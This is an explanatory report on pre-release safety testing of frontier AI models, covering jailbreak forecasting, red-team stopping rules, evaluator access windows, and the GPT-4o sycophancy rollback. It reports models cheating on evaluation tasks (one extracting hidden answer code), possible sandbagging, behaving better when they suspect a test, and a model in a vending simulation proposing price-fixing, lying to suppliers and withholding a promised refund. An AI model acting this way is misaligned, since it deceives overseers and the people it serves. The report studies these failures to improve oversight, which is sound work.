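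Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous substances. They had a version of Claude without safeguards write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the larger samples. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the average error for the worst query was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that came within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large factor could still be a small absolute error, but a developer would not know whether its own forecast was close or far off.

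The method did better at predicting how many queries would cross a danger level that none had crossed in testing. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of thousands. The paper also shows that risk can add up across many queries even when no single one looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

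Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. They predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time and were right in 75% of cases, which is useful but not accurate enough to decide a release.

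*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the same problem with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. The researchers tested it on 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the resulting queries to forecast the risk in the other 70%. This is a much shorter extrapolation. If they split the queries at random, most questions would also have had paraphrases in both groups, making the forecast easier than one about new questions.

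Anthropic could have used such a forecast to estimate what ten times as many attempts of the kind it had already seen would achieve, but not to predict what a new attacker with a new idea would do on day six.

### How long an expert needs

Another way to measure a safeguard is to time how long a skilled attacker takes to break it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done this for several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

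Each time may come from a single attempt, and single waiting times vary a lot. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the times followed the constant-chance model used above for GPT-4, a gap this large would appear about one time in 20. The attacks used are further evidence of a real improvement, because the expert broke the earlier system with a weakness that was already public but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

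The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and a system that was hard to break on biology could be much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the developer's effort on safeguards matters more.

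The most recent figure, from spring 2026, is for hacking rather than biology. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six hours can't be directly compared with the earlier seven for biology, because biology has been one of the best-defended subjects and the institute had found others easier to attack.

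Six or seven hours is a tiny fraction of the 3,700 that the public spent on Anthropic's filters. The systems and standards differ, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many amateur hours equal one expert hour, but the gap is a strong reason not to treat all testers' hours as equivalent. A system card that reports "1,000 hours" should also report who did the testing and how long the same people took to break earlier systems. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, so its times are also a poor estimate of how long most attackers would take.

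### A rule for when to stop

Anthropic's two campaigns ran for planned periods, and neither had a rule for stopping based on what testers were finding. Such a rule can be based on a statistical idea that Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme later applied it to software testing, where a machine feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to see what goes wrong. He treated each kind of program behaviour as a biologist would treat a species, and asked how likely the next input was to reveal a new one.

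For red teaming, sort the n findings so far into kinds and let f be the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

f / n

Any of the n findings can be treated as the last to arrive. It would have been new at that point only if no other finding was of the same kind, which is true of f of the n findings.

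Here is how the estimate might develop in a hypothetical eight-week campaign:

| End of week | Findings (n) | Kinds seen once (f) | Chance the next is new (f/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 2 | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| 4 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 6 | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| 8 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |

If the developer decides in advance to stop when the estimate falls below 5%, the campaign ends at week six. A more careful developer would allow for error in the estimate and stop only when the upper end of a standard 95% interval falls below 5%. If testers have also seen 12 kinds exactly twice by week six, the interval runs up to about 8%, so testing should continue. By week eight, with eight kinds seen twice, it runs up to about 4%, and testing can stop.

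Dividing f by tester-hours instead of findings estimates how often further testing would turn up a new kind of finding. If the first six weeks took 1,200 hours, the next new kind should take about 100 more. A developer could reasonably decide that 100 hours is too long to spend on finding a minor fault but well worth spending on a serious one.

The rule has a serious weakness because it assumes the next finding will come from the same process as the earlier ones. Suppose the developer brings in a new team after week eight. In its first week, the team reports 20 findings, and 12 of them are of new kinds, each seen once. That is a share of 60%, when the estimate was 1.5%. Adding the new findings to the old ones gives 18 kinds seen once among 420 findings, or 4.3%, which is still low enough for the developer to stop under the rule.

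Even when the team stays the same, attackers change their methods as they learn from failures and pursue rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports in the private bounty relied mainly on two approaches, and that weaknesses in the grading accounted for much of their success. Such findings contain many repeats, so f/n would probably have been low shortly before the public challenge produced a universal jailbreak. Fixing the model during testing causes a similar problem, because the old findings then describe a system that no longer exists.

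The rule also requires testers to cover the same ground more than once. According to UK AISI's 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, expert red teamers usually test each scenario only once because their time is expensive. If every scenario counts as its own kind, f equals n and testing never meets the rule's condition for stopping. With broad categories, almost everything is a repeat, so testing stops too early. The estimate also treats all kinds alike, so it doesn't distinguish a 2% chance of finding another rude answer from a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

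Despite these problems, the rule is still useful, though more for showing that testing should continue than for showing that it can stop. If f/n is 40% a week before launch, testers are still finding new problems at a high rate, and the developer should have to explain why it is releasing the model. Before treating a low value as a reason to stop, the developer should calculate it separately for each team and model version, bring in a new team, and see whether the value stays low. The developer could also set a minimum length for testing, as European regulators do for attack tests on banks.

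In 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a tool that applies a stopping rule to automated evaluations. It keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but only on existing tests.

### From weeks to hours

Automating the attacks might give developers thousands of hours' worth of testing in an afternoon. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that an AI agent can cut red teaming from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, and the agent is built on the company's software. A user tells the agent in ordinary language what to test, and it chooses attacks, runs them, grades the answers and writes a report.

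The claim is plausible for the work it covers. Dheekonda and colleagues say that testers now spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring tools by hand, and have to rebuild them when the results fall short. Their agent has a library of more than 45 attacks and 130 scoring methods, so it can save much of that labour. But it runs and combines known attacks, while the UK expert needed a new one, which took seven hours to develop.

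The case study also used an easy target. The agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model, and about 85% of its attacks succeeded without any code written by a person. Anyone can download Llama Scout, and UK AISI has found that such models are particularly hard to protect because users can easily remove the safeguards. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do against a well-defended system.

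Better evidence for automation comes from people who weren't selling a tool. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI says it found universal jailbreaks through intensive automated red teaming and used them to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could help decide which of two attacking models should get more computing power. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the difference between the two models was large.

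Automation can already find serious weaknesses, and developers should use as much of it as they can, but it would be a mistake to cut human testing by the same number of hours. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept using outside jailbreak testers alongside its automated attackers. Anthropic's experience supports doing both. Before the public challenge, its researchers tried thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks on the newer version of the filters. Fewer than 5% worked, and no single method got the model to answer all ten test questions. A team of two people had a method that got answers to all eight of the challenge's questions within a week of Anthropic opening a filtered model to the public.

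## Outside evaluators given weeks or days, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Outside organizations that test a model before release usually have to finish before a launch date the developer has chosen. Since late 2024, published testing periods have ranged from three working days to about four weeks.

A few organizations do most of this testing. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, measures how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of UK AISI.

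### The published windows

The fullest list of testing windows is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. In the table below, the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from METR's report, and the UK AISI and Apollo entries for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card. The other windows are based on miclchen's quotations from similar reports and system cards.

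| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | from 9 days before release | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | not given | mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, to an earlier checkpoint | not given |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | not given | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | from 28 days before release | three weeks |
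| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | from 7 days before release | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | from 4 November, 15 days before METR's report | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | from 11 days before release | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | not given | 3 working days |
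| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | from 12 days before release | preliminary tests only |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | not given | 8 days (2–9 April), on two checkpoints |

The time an evaluator has access to a model can differ a lot from the time it spends working on it. The evaluator may spend several days connecting the model to its own software, or lose the connection before launch. OpenAI and METR gave two different figures for the same work on o3, which shows how loosely people use these terms.

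The list probably isn't representative. Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Disclosure hasn't steadily improved. METR (2026) describes in detail the access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but not when that access began or how long it lasted. The listed windows also don't include the number of testers, so readers can't convert them into tester-hours.

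### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. According to miclchen, the four weeks between first checkpoint and release are the longest documented testing window for any recent model. They also match the 20 working days that the European Union's code for AI developers suggests for most tests.

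METR asked whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or sabotage its developer's work. It also asked whether such a model could acquire money and computers and avoid shutdown without human help, which METR calls "rogue replication".

The main measurement was a "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

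P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, h was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes. Those two figures make β about 0.83, so the curve predicts success on a 20-hour task about one time in seven. METR tried GPT-5 on two projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and the model failed every attempt.

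METR couldn't tell from GPT-5's answers alone whether the score was too low. The model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or OpenAI might have known how to get better work out of it. METR therefore needed information from OpenAI as well as access to the model. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and found that sandbagging was unlikely but that the model had cheated on many tasks. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

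According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. OpenAI also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not check them independently.

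METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research to a dangerous degree or to replicate on its own. It concluded the same about further models, up to an improvement over GPT-5 about as large as GPT-5's over its predecessor, o3. This conclusion was much more useful than a score because it covered models that OpenAI might already be building. But it depended on OpenAI's answers and on capabilities not jumping suddenly. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones, and that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing sensitive information.

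In November METR found seven faulty tasks in its set that it had missed during the four-week evaluation, some of which relied on tools that the model didn't have. Leaving them out raises GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, to nearly three hours. METR didn't think an error of this size affected its risk assessment.

METR did a small part of the outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, an average of about 12 hours each. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement used GPT-5 to plan violent attacks and compared its answers with o3's without knowing which model had written which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time.

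Two other outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI made some fixes before release and planned further work on other risks the groups had found, so GPT-5 launched with known problems. Microsoft's red team also spent "several weeks" testing GPT-5, using more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations. But miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is hardly independent.

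### Three days and no verdict on Opus 4.6

UK AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. It focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it as a research assistant. AISI ran an existing set of tasks and compared the results with those for two earlier models.

| UK AISI's measurements | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
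|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

UK AISI found no sabotage, but its published summary doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate. UK AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. It later confirmed that its findings from an early snapshot seemed representative of the final model too.

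Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another the following Monday. In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and said that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. According to miclchen, Apollo said its testing window was shorter than the time between receiving the checkpoints and the launch.

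Apollo was right not to base a favourable report on a clean preliminary test. A deceptive model might never misbehave when it recognises a test, but misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises none of 20 independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is about one in a million. If it recognises 95% of such tests, the chance is about 60%. If it recognises every test, it will pass any number of them. Apollo could have run its existing scenarios many more times in the days it had, but it would have learned very little from the extra runs.

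Apollo and UK AISI seem to disagree about how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, with Apollo reporting a high rate and UK AISI reporting 2.3%. They used different scenarios and may have tested different checkpoints, and Apollo's scenarios may have looked more like tests. UK AISI also found that the model was better than its predecessors at recognizing a test when asked, so the low rate of mentions doesn't mean it was rarely aware of being tested.

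Andon Labs, another outside evaluator, came across troubling behaviour while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a vending-machine business over a simulated year. The model proposed price-fixing to competitors, lied to suppliers, and told a customer that a refund was coming, then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize profit, which may explain some of this, but Andon saw such behaviour more often than in earlier models.

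Anthropic's own staff, also working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests, though it didn't think Opus 4.6 had done so. After release, Anthropic corrected two benchmark results because an improved detector had found cheating that the original one missed. The corrections barely changed the scores.

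Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and its chief executive made the final decision on safeguards, drawing on internal tests, outside experts and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic said it could no longer easily rule this out with benchmarks, so it relied on the employees' judgement. It released the model without waiting for Apollo to develop new tests.

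### Does it matter that a model suspects a test?

A model's suspicion that it is being tested might not affect its behavior. To find out, researchers have to change that suspicion and keep everything else the same.

Apollo and OpenAI tested whether o3's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour by editing its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that suspicion affected o3's behaviour, because the researchers changed it directly instead of only observing that it correlated with good conduct. The effect may be much larger or smaller in other models.

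Anthropic tried something similar on Opus 4.6, but changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Staff gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to find a direction associated with being tested, then weakened that direction while the model worked. To check whether just any disturbance would have the same effect, they also weakened directions from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving or leaving.

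They tried four directions that represent the model's suspicion of being tested. Weakening one moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions, while the other three and the controls had much smaller effects. The changed model still behaved better than an unmodified Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. It also offers a more reassuring explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and would do the same with real users.

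Reading the model's reasoning won't reveal every case in which it suspects a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, and found unspoken awareness of evaluation at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated its suspicion only 0.8% of the time. An outside evaluator with access to the reasoning but not the activations would have missed most of these cases.

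### What another week makes possible

In three days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built and compare the results with those for earlier models. This can be very informative if the old tests still suit the new model. UK AISI learned a good deal about refusals and awareness in that time, but the only route to harm it tested was research sabotage.

In a week, people can attempt some attacks on a model. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that short windows allow basic prompting and red teaming, which can uncover obvious weaknesses and draw out some of a model's abilities. Longer windows let evaluators design, adapt and debug their methods.

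METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows where the days go:

| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR received an early checkpoint |
| 5 | It gained access to the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist |
| 7 | It received a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11 | METR learned that the second checkpoint was to count as final |
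| 12 | It learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 | It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI |

If METR had been given only one week, its work would have ended on the day it learned which version was final, before it heard about the bug. It reran its tests after 12 November and published on 19 November, so the final results came from about a week of a two-week evaluation. A developer that promises a certain number of days should start counting when the evaluator has a working version of the model the developer intends to release.

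An evaluator with four weeks has time to recover from a mistake of this kind. It can investigate why the model failed particular tasks, ask the developer questions, and reconsider its conclusions after hearing the answers. But METR's three weeks of work on GPT-5 relied largely on a method it already had. Apollo wanted time to invent new experiments for Opus 4.6, and no published evidence shows that four weeks would have been enough for that.

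### Goodwill and its limits

The evaluators who complained to Axios about short windows and shared, rate-limited connections also worried about depending on companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to the short windows and limited access. An evaluator may fear losing access next time if it publishes a harsh report or complains loudly about having three days.

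The contracts give developers further power. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, its right to approve publications covers the outputs of unreleased models and the work evaluators produce with them. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and says the public shouldn't treat METR's evaluations as formal oversight.

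Money is a problem even for evaluators who are satisfied with their access. METR takes no payment for these evaluations but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

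Developers have reasonable replies to some of these complaints. The model keeps changing until shortly before launch, so an evaluator that starts a month early will do much of its testing on a version that nobody will use. Freezing the model for a month would delay any improvements or safety fixes the developer still planned to make. Longer testing also requires more work from the developer's staff, who have to maintain the connections, answer questions and review reports when they are busiest.

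Developers also have to protect an unreleased model, and sometimes protect other people from it. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills, meant to isolate some tests from the internet but misconfigured the environment, and the models got online. This is a strong reason to inspect an evaluator's security before handing over a capable model, but a weaker reason to keep testing windows short, since the same mistake could happen on the first day. Keeping the work in-house doesn't remove the danger either, since OpenAI's own tests also went wrong in the summer of 2026.

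Outsiders have a harder time judging how much a delay would hurt a developer. Waiting a month might lose it a lot of sales and let a competitor launch first. But the developer decides when outside testing starts as well as when the model launches, and it can often run that testing alongside its own. If evaluators get three days, the developer should explain why they couldn't have started two weeks earlier.

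### Whether time or access is the tighter limit

Apollo argues that external evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It wants them to have the model's raw reasoning and internal activations, a version with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also wants them to have any method the developer has for making the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the experiments on o3 and Opus 4.6 support its case, because nobody could have done them with ordinary access to the models.

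Good access can also save time. If Apollo had been able to reduce Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested, it could have rerun its existing scenarios to see whether the results changed, instead of inventing scenarios realistic enough to fool the model. This would have produced some evidence in the days available, though not conclusive evidence, because the technique is new and may not remove all of the suspicion.

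Sometimes an evaluator can save time by reviewing the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups could afford to repeat this. OpenAI instead shared its methods and results with external reviewers over several weeks and, by its own account, changed the training process in response to their advice. Reviewers may still miss problems that they would have found by running the experiments themselves.

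METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that access isn't always enough. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

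| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Another two weeks with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes, which take a long time to build.

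Limited access currently seems to hinder tests for deception more than limited time does. An evaluator who can't see or change the model's internal representations may learn little from a month of tests that find no deception. Time with a helpful-only version probably matters more in tests for dangerous knowledge or hacking skill, because the main difficulty there is getting the model to do its best.

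Evaluators can develop some new methods before a launch approaches, using models that are already public. Two months passed between the release of Opus 4.5 and the day Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6. With deep access to Opus 4.5 during those months, Apollo could have built and debugged its experiments without delaying Anthropic's launch. Some of them might have failed on the new model, but Apollo could have used its twelve days to find out which.

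## GPT-4o and a harm that no release test measured

METR and UK AISI knew what kind of danger they were testing for, but a model can also have a fault that its release tests don't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that passed its release checks but flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This fault is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by being overly agreeable instead of giving better answers.

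OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and received it.

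OpenAI reportedly compressed the safety testing for GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, and more time might have solved that problem. It hasn't said how long it tested the 2025 update, but it doesn't blame a lack of time in either of its accounts of that update.

### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

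A made-up example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

which is when w is more than one third. Now suppose w starts at zero and each of three changes has the effect of raising it by 0.15. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, and so do any two. All three put the flattering answer ahead, and someone who had tested them one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

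OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety tests | mainly misuse by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | some testers thought it slightly off |
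| Trial with a small number of users | ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | users seemed to like it |

None of these measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published principles for its models, discourages it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company had already identified sycophancy as a harm, but it still needed to build a test for it and let the result stop a launch. OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and doesn't say whether it red-teamed this update.

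The hands-on testers were experienced model designers, and OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks". They did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good test scores and positive feedback from users. It released the update because of the user feedback, and later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because a feeling that something is off doesn't give colleagues a prompt they can rerun or a failure rate they can compare with the previous version's.

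The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

A few days of public use exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which the release process had missed. This suggests the flattery was not hard to find, and a tester looking for it might have needed only an afternoon. Its possible consequences, such as dependence on the chatbot or a stronger delusion, take longer to develop, and the speed of the withdrawal doesn't show how many people, if any, suffered them.

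OpenAI then changed its release rules. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then it had measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. For some models, it planned an optional "alpha" phase where volunteers could give feedback before release. OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. It now says it will explain even small updates and their known limitations.

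### What the lawsuits allege

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve of the suits together. The plaintiffs' petition alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and that "heightened sycophancy", a persistent memory and humanlike mannerisms fostered psychological dependence. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that five of the eight suits in the petition concern deaths, including those of two minors, and warns that the petition is a partisan document.

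The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules on defective products. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says a court's acceptance of that position would be decisive, although the suits also allege negligence.

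The rulings reported along the way were procedural. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 ruling that let a federal suit continue alongside a related state case. In August, the judge in charge of the grouped cases approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

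Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the states accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and of using sycophancy to keep people engaged. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

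The April 2025 update alone cannot explain some of these cases. Legal Newsline describes a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the preceding weeks, about three months after OpenAI withdrew the update. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles Charbel Habib, who is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son in April 2026. If the allegations are true, going back to the earlier version did not remove the problem. The suits may eventually reveal more about the testing than OpenAI has published, since the plaintiffs expect to go through terabytes of stored data.

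### What a longer window would and would not fix

More testing time would have helped most with harm that builds slowly. OpenAI admits it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy every conversation and still be more isolated by the end of the month. A three-month trial can reveal a change like this that a one-week trial would miss. Drug developers follow patients for months or years for the same reason.

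Longer testing helps less with harm that depends on the user. Encouragement that helps one person may strengthen another's delusion, so a trial has to include enough vulnerable people to detect the harm. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial with 10,000 users, that is about seven people. If the new model gave harmful answers to four of them and the old model to two, nobody would notice the difference in average ratings. A longer or larger trial would include more such people, but another month of testing by OpenAI's own staff might include none.

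Without an agreed list of harms, extra weeks of testing are useful only if somebody spends them looking for gaps in the tests. OpenAI could have rerun its existing tests for six months without measuring sycophancy, and it had already had time to notice that they didn't cover it.

Testers also have to define which answers count as failures before they can count them, and more time does not settle this. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are a failure whoever receives them, but it is much harder to say how much warmth towards a lonely person is too much.

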